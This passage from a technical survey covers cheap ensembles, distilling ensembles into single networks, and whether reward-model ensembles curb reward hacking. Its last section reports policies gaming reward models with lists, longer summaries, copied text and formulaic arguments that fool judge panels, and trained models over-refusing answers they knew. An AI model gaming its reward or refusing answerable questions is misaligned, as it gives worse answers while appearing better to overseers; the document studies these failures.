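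The ImageNet results broadly fit this prediction. The ensemble's calibration error stayed nearly constant as corruption increased, but its AUROC on unfamiliar objects that resemble the known classes was 0.780, slightly below a single network's 0.790. On the bird task, members of such an ensemble could rely on different features only if the pretrained network already represented both the bird and the background.

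### Getting disagreement from one trained network

An engineer who already has a trained network can look for other networks that fit the training data equally well without training them from scratch. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds such networks as follows:

1. Add a random change to the weights of one hidden layer.
2. Run a sample of training inputs through the original and the changed network.
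3. Refit the next layer by least squares, so that its outputs on those inputs match the original ones as closely as possible. This step needs no labels.
4. Repeat with new random changes to get more members.

A simplified version of the bird task shows why the members can disagree. Let b be the evidence from the bird and g the evidence from the background, each +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". Suppose the original network's score is g, and b equals g on every training image. One random change turns the hidden signal into g + 0.5b, which is 1.5g on the training images, so the correction divides it by 1.5. Another gives g − 0.5b, which is 0.5g on those images, so the correction doubles it.

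Both members now match the original on every training image. On a landbird over water (g = 1, b = −1), their scores are 0.33 and 3, or probabilities of 0.58 and 0.95 for "waterbird". The members disagree, although both are still wrong. As with a critic, this works only if the network's features contain information about the bird.

Quint tested the method on predicting the movements of simulated robots. The networks learned from skilled movements, and the shifted data came from random actions. On two of the robots, the members disagreed more on inputs further from the training data, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.75. The method detected random actions almost perfectly on three robots, with AUROCs of at least 0.98, but on a humanoid robot the AUROC was 0.34, which is worse than chance. The ensemble was therefore generally more certain about the humanoid's unfamiliar movements than its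 familiar ones.

On CIFAR-10, the method detected unfamiliar images slightly better than a deep ensemble of five models. For unfamiliar images similar to the training classes, its AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.911 for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble was more accurate on familiar images, at 96.6% compared with 95.6%. The detection scores used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes each member's own uncertainty, so they don't show how much disagreement contributed.

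Building an ensemble from a single trained network saves a lot of training time. One CIFAR-10 network took 8,010 seconds to train, and building the ensemble from it added at most about 100 seconds. Quint estimates that training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds, or more than four and a half days. Both kinds of ensemble took about the same time to make predictions.

Local ensembles, which Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*, introduced, don't create any members. They estimate how much the prediction would vary among nearby networks with almost the same training loss:

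1. Find the m directions in weight space in which the training loss curves most steeply. The training data constrain the network most strongly in these directions.
2. For a new input x, calculate g(x), the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights.
3. Remove the part of the gradient that lies along the steep directions, and use the length of the rest as the score:

score = ‖(I − UUᵀ) g(x)‖

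Here the columns of U are the m steep directions. For small changes to the weights, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the nearby networks' predictions.

Suppose a network classifies birds by the sum w₁b + w₂g, and b again equals g on every training image. Only w₁ + w₂ affects the training loss, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. On a matching image, that change doesn't affect the prediction either, and the score is 0. On a mismatched image, the prediction's gradient lies entirely along this unconstrained direction, and the score is 1.41. The scores are the same even if the network currently relies only on the background. A local ensemble could therefore detect a shortcut that every network in an ordinary ensemble had learned.

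Madras and colleagues compared the score with the disagreement of twenty separately trained networks on four small datasets and found correlations from 0.50 to 0.87. They then tested the score on shortcuts in CelebA. In one task, networks learned to recognise men from photographs in which all the men and none of the women wore glasses. The score was supposed to pick out new photographs that broke this pattern. The table gives the AUROC for two labels and two shortcuts. One version of the score uses the gradient of the prediction. The other uses the gradient of the loss and takes the lowest score over the possible labels.

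| Score | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network's uncertainty | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Local ensemble, prediction | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Local ensemble, loss | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The loss version was only slightly better than the network's own uncertainty on the first two tasks, and close to chance on the others. The prediction version did best on the last task but worse than chance on the first. To know which version to use, an engineer would need labelled examples where the shortcut fails, and those examples would already reveal the problem.

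Memory is the method's main practical limit. These tests used 3,000 steep directions, each stored as one number per network weight. For a network with a billion weights, storing them would take 3 trillion numbers. Madras and colleagues say the method can't fully replace an ensemble, because separately trained networks can reach solutions far from the original.

The next table gives costs as multiples of those for one network, with M as the number of members or runs.

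| Method | What the members share | Training | Storage | Prediction | Disagreement on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Design and training data | M | M | M | Baseline |
| MC dropout | All weights | 1 | 1 | M | Half the baseline on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
| BatchEnsemble | Nearly all weights | 1 to M | About 1 | M | Under 5% of the baseline on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
| Snapshots | One training run | 1 | M | M | 40% of the baseline on house numbers |
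| Late branching | The first part of training | 1 to M | M | M | 37% of the baseline on recent web text, with half of training shared |
| LoRA ensemble | A pretrained network | One pretraining run and M cheap fine-tuning runs | Slightly over 1 | M | A quarter to a half of that of late branches on recent web text |
| Perturb-and-Correct | All but a few layers | Slightly over 1 | Slightly over 1 | Up to M | Rises with distance from the training data on two simulated robots |
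| Local ensemble | No separate members | 1, plus finding the steep directions | 1 + m | One prediction and its gradient | Estimated, not measured; AUROC of 0.36 to 0.77 for broken shortcuts |

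## Does distilling an ensemble preserve its benefits?

Most of the cheaper ensembles still have to run once per member for every prediction. Distillation avoids this by training a single network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble, whose members are its teachers. The standard loss is

loss = average over inputs x of KL(p̄(y|x) ‖ q(y|x))

where p̄ is the ensemble's average prediction, q is the student's prediction and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The inputs need no labels, because the ensemble supplies the targets. Engineers usually also divide the raw outputs of both sides by a temperature, such as 4, during training. This gives the small probabilities of unlikely classes more influence.

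Distillation preserves much of an ensemble's gain in accuracy. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, distilled ensembles of 100 networks into one. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 8.0% for an ordinary network, 6.2% for the ensemble and 6.7% for the distilled network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 30.4%, 26.3% and 28.0%. For models that write out their reasoning, *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves that a single model fitted to an ensemble's majority-vote reasoning on unlabelled prompts learns at the same rate as the ensemble.

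### What an average can't teach

If two ensemble members both give "waterbird" a probability of 0.5, the student gets the same target as it would if one member gave 1 and the other gave 0. The disagreement score is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

Training the student on each member's prediction separately doesn't help, because

(1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ q) = KL(p̄ ‖ q) + (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

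The last term is the members' disagreement. It doesn't depend on q, so it has no effect on what the student learns.

### Predicting the spread of the members

Malinin and colleagues' solution, ensemble distribution distillation, trains the student to predict a distribution over the members' predictions. They use a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α for each class. The student's probability for a class is that class's α divided by the sum of all the αs. A larger sum means the student predicts closer agreement among the members.

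With two classes, a student could output the Dirichlet parameters (100, 100) when two ensemble members both predict 0.5, and (0.1, 0.1) when one predicts 1 and the other predicts 0. Both outputs give an average prediction of 0.5, but their disagreement scores are 0.004 and 0.81 bits. The student learns to output these parameters by maximising the likelihood of the individual members' predictions. Training starts at a high temperature, which brings the members' predictions closer together and makes them easier to fit, and then gradually lowers the temperature to 1.

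Malinin and colleagues tested how well each model tells familiar images apart from those in LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The table gives each model's AUROC, calculated from disagreement for the ensemble and the Dirichlet students and from the entropy of the prediction for the other two.

| Training data | Single network | Ensemble | Ordinary student | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student, extra images |
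|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.738 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.703 |

On the first two datasets, the ordinary student was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than a network trained without an ensemble, but it classified familiar images more accurately. The Dirichlet student recovered much of the ensemble's advantage, especially when it was also trained on images from another dataset, which needed the ensemble's predictions but no labels. These extra images also raised the ordinary student's AUROC to 0.806 on CIFAR-100, but did not help it on CIFAR-10.

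The extra images address underspecification in distillation itself, since many students can match the ensemble on the training inputs but differ elsewhere. In an experiment with points arranged in three spirals, the Dirichlet student matched the ensemble near the training data but predicted little disagreement in some regions far away. Adding a ring of distant points to the training data, with the ensemble's predictions for them, fixed this.

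A Dirichlet distribution also can't represent some patterns of disagreement, such as one cluster of members at 0.3 and another at 0.7. On unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 student's predictions were consistently more uncertain than the ensemble's. This didn't hurt the ranking of images, but a warning threshold chosen for the ensemble might not suit the student. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) adds that training a Dirichlet student can be unstable, and proposes a method based on Gaussian distributions instead.

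### One head for each member

Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, keep the members separate. Their student has a shared body and one output head per member, and it minimises

(1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ qₘ)

where qₘ is the prediction of head m. Training first fits a single head to the ensemble's average. It then makes M copies of that head and trains each copy to imitate its own member.

Hydra makes no assumption about the shape of the ensemble's disagreement, but can still lose most of it. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the average disagreement score was 0.106 for an ensemble of fifty networks, 0.028 for a Dirichlet student and 0.007 for Hydra. Hydra was the most accurate of the students, at 89.9%, compared with 92.3% for the ensemble.

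On shifted data, neither Hydra nor the Dirichlet student was consistently closer to the ensemble. On rotated handwritten digits, Hydra's disagreement scores differed from the ensemble's by 0.05 on average, while the Dirichlet student's differed by 0.29. The Dirichlet student was closer on pictures of clothing and on shifted CIFAR-10 images, though the results varied a lot between runs.

Hydra's fifty heads also take up space. According to Tran and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 version needs 13% of the ensemble's computation and 29% of its parameters. That is about as much computation as seven separate networks and as much storage as fourteen. Keeping six of the original fifty networks would use less of both and should preserve more than 80% of the disagreement.

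### Members agree on their training data

*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) identifies one reason such students lose disagreement. Large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so the ensemble members give nearly identical predictions on them. A student trained on the same images therefore has almost no disagreement to copy. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) makes the same point about Dirichlet students and proposes a method that needs no separately trained ensemble.

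The strict version of the bird task, with no mismatched training images, is an extreme case. Suppose three teachers rely on the background and two on the bird. All five can give the same answers on every training image, so a student whose heads all rely on the background would match them perfectly. Its heads would then agree with each other on mismatched images, where the teachers would disagree.

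Nam and colleagues make small changes to the training images to bring out differences between the teachers:

1. Pick one teacher at random, and draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Find the direction in which changing the image's pixels most quickly increases the weighted sum of that teacher's outputs.
3. Move the image a small distance in that direction.
4. Train each member of the student to match its own teacher on the changed image, and to predict the true label on the original.

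The changes to the images greatly increased disagreement among the teachers, while random noise barely affected it. One teacher was enough to choose the direction of a change, because the same change also shifted the other teachers' predictions, in different ways. Changes designed to cause errors produced a less accurate student than distillation on unchanged images.

The students were BatchEnsembles, which save storage but still run once per member. On CIFAR-100, a four-member student reached 80.5% accuracy with ordinary distillation and 81.9% with the changed images, compared with 82.5% for its teachers. The changed images also improved its log loss from the level of an ensemble of about 1.6 separate networks to the level of 3.3. On CIFAR-10, they improved log loss but not accuracy. The next table shows accuracy and then calibration error on corrupted images.

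| Model with four members | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (the teachers) | 73.5%, 9.3% | 53.9%, 9.6% |
| BatchEnsemble, no distillation | 70.4%, 20.4% | 52.4%, 25.5% |
| Distilled on ordinary images | 72.7%, 19.6% | 53.0%, 21.6% |
| Distilled on changed images | 70.5%, 17.8% | 53.9%, 10.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the method nearly closed the gap with the teachers. On CIFAR-10, it slightly improved calibration but lost almost all the accuracy gain from ordinary distillation. The student's members disagreed more on ordinary test images, but these experiments don't show whether their disagreement identifies errors.

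### Students can relearn a shortcut

Distillation can also undo a correction for a spurious correlation. Kenfack and colleagues trained ResNet-50 teachers, corrected them by retraining the last layer, and distilled ten teachers into a smaller ResNet-18 using only their predictions. For CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, they used language models of two sizes. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

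| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrected teacher | 90.9% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| Small student, teachers averaged | 82.9% | 83.4% | 75.0% |
| Small student, teachers weighted | 87.9% | 91.9% | 75.9% |
| Small network, no distillation, last layer retrained | 86.7% | 88.9% | 76.5% |

Distilling ten corrected teachers with ordinary averaging produced a student whose worst-group accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower than a single teacher's. The student also did worse on this measure than a small network trained on the labels and corrected directly.

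In a run with five teachers, accuracy by group suggests that the student had relearned the background rule. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 82.1% on waterbirds on land, and from 94.3% to 87.4% on landbirds over water. It stayed the same or rose slightly on the two groups where bird and background match. This makes sense because the student learns from the original training images, where the background predicts the teachers' answers about 95% of the time even if the teachers use only the bird.

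Kenfack and colleagues attribute the loss to the student's smaller size. When the student was another ResNet-50, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.2%, less than a point below the teacher's. On CelebA it was 88.3%, but the paper gives both 90.1% and 88.2% for the corrected ResNet-50 teacher, so the student lost either about 2 points or nothing. With uncorrected teachers, distillation lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 7.7 points for a small network and 1.9 points for a large one, compared with training on labels.

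Their remedy gives more weight to teachers that differ from a biased network, which can be any ordinary network that has learned the shortcut. For each image, the method calculates the gradient that would move the student towards each teacher, and the gradient that would move it towards the biased network. The weight of teacher t is

Wₜ = 1 − cos(gradient for teacher t, gradient for the biased network)

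The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the student's prediction for a waterbird in a forest is evenly split between the two classes, and the biased network's gradient pushes it towards "landbird". A teacher whose gradient also pushes towards "landbird" gets a weight of 0, and one whose gradient pushes towards "waterbird" gets a weight of 2. All three datasets have only two classes, so both gradients for a single image lie along the same line and the weight can only be 0 or 2.

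The weighting recovered 5 points on Waterbirds and 8.5 on CelebA, where the student outperformed its corrected teachers. It also worked when only one teacher in five had been corrected, while other methods followed the biased majority. But the weighting has no better teacher to favour if they all rely on the background. When no teacher was corrected, the student reached only 55.0% on Waterbirds, about the same as a small network trained on labels.

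### Distilling uncertainty in language models

Several recent methods distil uncertainty into language models, but their teachers are usually variations of one model instead of separately trained networks. *Dist2ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) has two versions. For classification, the student matches the average prediction of a model whose weights are randomly varied, so it doesn't learn how much the variations disagree. For open questions, the original model answers each question many times, and the student learns to list the most common answers with their frequencies (for example, 60% A, 30% B and 10% C). *Dist2ill* reports better calibration on commonsense and mathematical reasoning, but its summary of the experiments doesn't mention distribution shift.

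*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the prompt alone, how much a language model's sampled answers will vary in meaning. The prediction captures only the variation within one model, so it may miss a mistake that an ensemble of different models would reveal.

Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, tested distilled models under distribution shift. Their teachers were versions of the language model Mistral 7B that differed in their prompts or in small random changes to their weights. The students classified text such as product reviews and ran 11 to 36 times as fast as the teacher that used several prompts. The researchers report that the students matched their teachers' accuracy and uncertainty on familiar and out-of-distribution text.

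One of Nemani and colleagues' two kinds of student predicts a Dirichlet distribution, so it can represent some disagreement. They calculate each of the distribution's parameters, α, as 1 plus a positive number. With two classes, this keeps the disagreement score below 0.28 bits, the score for a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Two teachers that confidently give opposite answers have a score of 1 bit, so this student can't reproduce an ensemble's highest disagreement scores.

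## Do ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking?

Developers often train language models to write answers that people prefer. People can't judge every answer during training, so developers train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on examples in which people compared two answers to the same prompt. If the answers get scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

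1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The scores then guide the policy, the language model that writes the answers. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy's weights to raise its average score, usually with a penalty of λ times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score without giving better answers.

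### Optimisation finds the errors

If a reward model overrates one answer in a thousand, a policy can learn to give that answer nearly every time, whereas a classifier with the same error rate is still right about 99.9% of photographs.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known result that the ideal policy for a given λ multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the original policy gives a trick answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores it one point higher than the other answers even though it is no better. The trick answer's share rises to 0.7% with λ = 0.5 and to 96% with λ = 0.1.

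Averaging the scores of five reward models reduces the error to 0.2 if only one of them overrates the trick by a point, and the trick's share then stays at 0.7% even with λ = 0.1. If all five overrate it by a point, the share is 96% again.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, training on its average score approaches the result of training on the true reward. Their proof assumes that the members are independent and correct on average, which rules out shared errors.

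Choosing from more answers can also cancel an ensemble's advantage. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the best-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the scoring error across answers to a prompt. This bound assumes that very large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. In the earlier example of five members whose errors correlate at 0.6, v is 68% of a single model's, so the ensemble has the same bound with 453 answers as a single model has with 64.

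### Ways to combine the scores

An ensemble can also lower an answer's score when its members disagree. The table compares four rules on made-up answers.

| Answer | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent, rated correctly | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor, overrated by one member | 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
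| Excellent, underrated by one member | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor, overrated by all members | 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the poor answer that one member overrates above the decent one. The minimum and the mean minus deviation avoid this mistake, but they rank the excellent answer below the decent one because one member underrates it. The median gets both cases right, though it would fail if three members made the same mistake. Every rule gives its highest score to the poor answer that all members overrate.

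The median and minimum also require the members to use comparable scales. The training loss depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model could add 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt without changing its predictions. That model would then have no effect on the minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this by adding a loss term that pushes the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

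### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models vary when they differ only in their random seeds. They pretrained the language model T5 five times, each time with a different seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task. They repeated this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

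The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, the standard deviation of their accuracy was between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, depending on the task. But they often gave different answers the highest score. When two of the largest models scored the same 64 Reddit summaries, their top-scoring summary was the same 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they didn't.

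Summaries selected with one reward model also showed a smaller gain when other reward models scored them. Selecting the best of 64 raised the average score by 2.21 points under the model used for selection, 1.96 under models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 under models with a different one. About a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared under models with different pretraining, and scoring with models with the same pretraining revealed less than half of that loss. In reinforcement learning, the reward models' scores agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

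The researchers then built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretraining seed and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, while the members of a pretraining ensemble each have their own pretraining seed. A larger T5 reward model judged the results. With the largest members and best-of-64 sampling, the chosen Reddit summary beat one from the original policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble. Both ensemble figures use the mean of the members' scores.

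The choice of scoring rule mattered less. For the same pretraining ensemble, the four rules gave win rates from 88.3% (with the minimum rule) to 90.0% (with the mean). The more conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task.

Reinforcement learning optimized against the ensembles more strongly. The next table shows the average score that the larger model gave to assistants trained with the smallest reward models. A lower λ lets the policy move further from its starting point.

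| Reward | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

At the weakest penalty, all three policies scored worse than they had at λ = 0.05, but the pretraining ensemble's score fell much less. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, neither kind of ensemble's score fell like this on this task, even at λ = 0.01.

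The larger T5 model may have missed some of the reward hacking because it was trained on the same human preferences as the smaller ones. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, as a judge. Its ratings were also better for ensembles than for single reward models, but they revealed more reward hacking than the T5 model's had.

### Errors that the members shared

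To see what the policies had learned, Eisenstein and colleagues trained them against a pretraining ensemble and against each of its members separately.

On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they rejected them. On the Reddit task, the ensemble's summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.

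The policies that summarised news learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, and ensembling helped little on this task.

According to the researchers, training moves the policy far from the answers people compared, to where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. A slight preference for longer summaries is a spurious correlation, much like the background in the bird task. If all the members learn to reward length, subtracting their disagreement from the score won't correct it.

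### Why another study found stronger protection

Coste, Anwar and colleagues were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Each of their ensembles had five reward models, which shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The team compared the mean of the five rewards with two conservative rules: the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

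In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the conservative rules prevented quality from falling as n grew. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75% over single reward models (70% in the paper's abstract). The plain mean still allowed some reward hacking with the flipped labels.

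In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced reward hacking but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance.

How each study defined a good answer probably explains much of the difference. Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, both to label the training data and to grade the final answers. If the gold model overrated lists, an ensemble that learned to do the same made no error by the study's measure. Flipping labels at random adds errors, but these don't consistently favour a feature such as length. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on real human preferences, from which the models could learn misleading patterns, and looked for those patterns in the policies' answers. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence,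 which gave it more opportunity to find errors the reward models shared.

Each study found that ensembles beat single reward models, and Coste and colleagues might have found even more protection if their ensemble members had used different pretraining seeds. But that takes a lot of compute, because each member needs its own pretraining run.

Averaging the weights of several reward models into one network takes less compute than running an ensemble, because only one model has to run. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found that this makes scores more reliable on unfamiliar data. However, a single network gives only one score, so a conservative rule has no disagreement to use. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work on weight averaging covers only models that share their pretraining, so it doesn't use the more helpful diversity that comes from separate pretraining.

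### Newer reward models and panels of judges

Studies from 2026 support the conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, although most of them use fairly small models.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, even after controlling for the source and amount of preference data. An ensemble built on a single pretrained model may therefore share that model's biases, however many times its developers repeat the fine-tuning.

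Afrin and Shihab tested five evaluators on school mathematics problems, using their scores to choose among 32 answers to each problem from a small language model. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single evaluators. None of the more elaborate rules for combining the scores was clearly better than the mean. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the ensemble usually missed a correct answer when there was one.

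Developers can also ask existing language models to judge answers instead of training a reward model. The judges' errors are correlated, as language models' errors generally are. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used a panel of judge models to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. The judges were the model itself and three models from other developers. Each judge was asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the log probabilities they gave to "Yes".

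This reward falls sharply if even one judge is unconvinced. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four gave it 0.31. Accuracy still rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept increasing, as had happened when the model was its own only judge. The policy had found formulaic arguments that most of the judges accepted. Showing the judge the correct answer on some of the training problems did help. With a single judge, doing this on just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

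Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. Yue and Vance (*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, 2026) trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer was supposed to earn 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" half a point, but judges decided which answers were correct. To discourage guessing, the researchers made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

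The judges were especially doubtful about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with a majority vote of five judges, the Qwen model refused to name 85% of the former capitals it had known, and the Llama model refused to name 95%. When four of the judges were each used alone, the figures were 89% to 98% for Llama and 53% to 82% for Qwen, so the vote was worse for Qwen than any of those four judges.

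When the researchers prevented models trained with the individual judges from saying "I don't know", the models could still correctly name at least 90% of the capitals they had refused to name. When trained with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, both models learned to abstain without refusing any question they could answer correctly.
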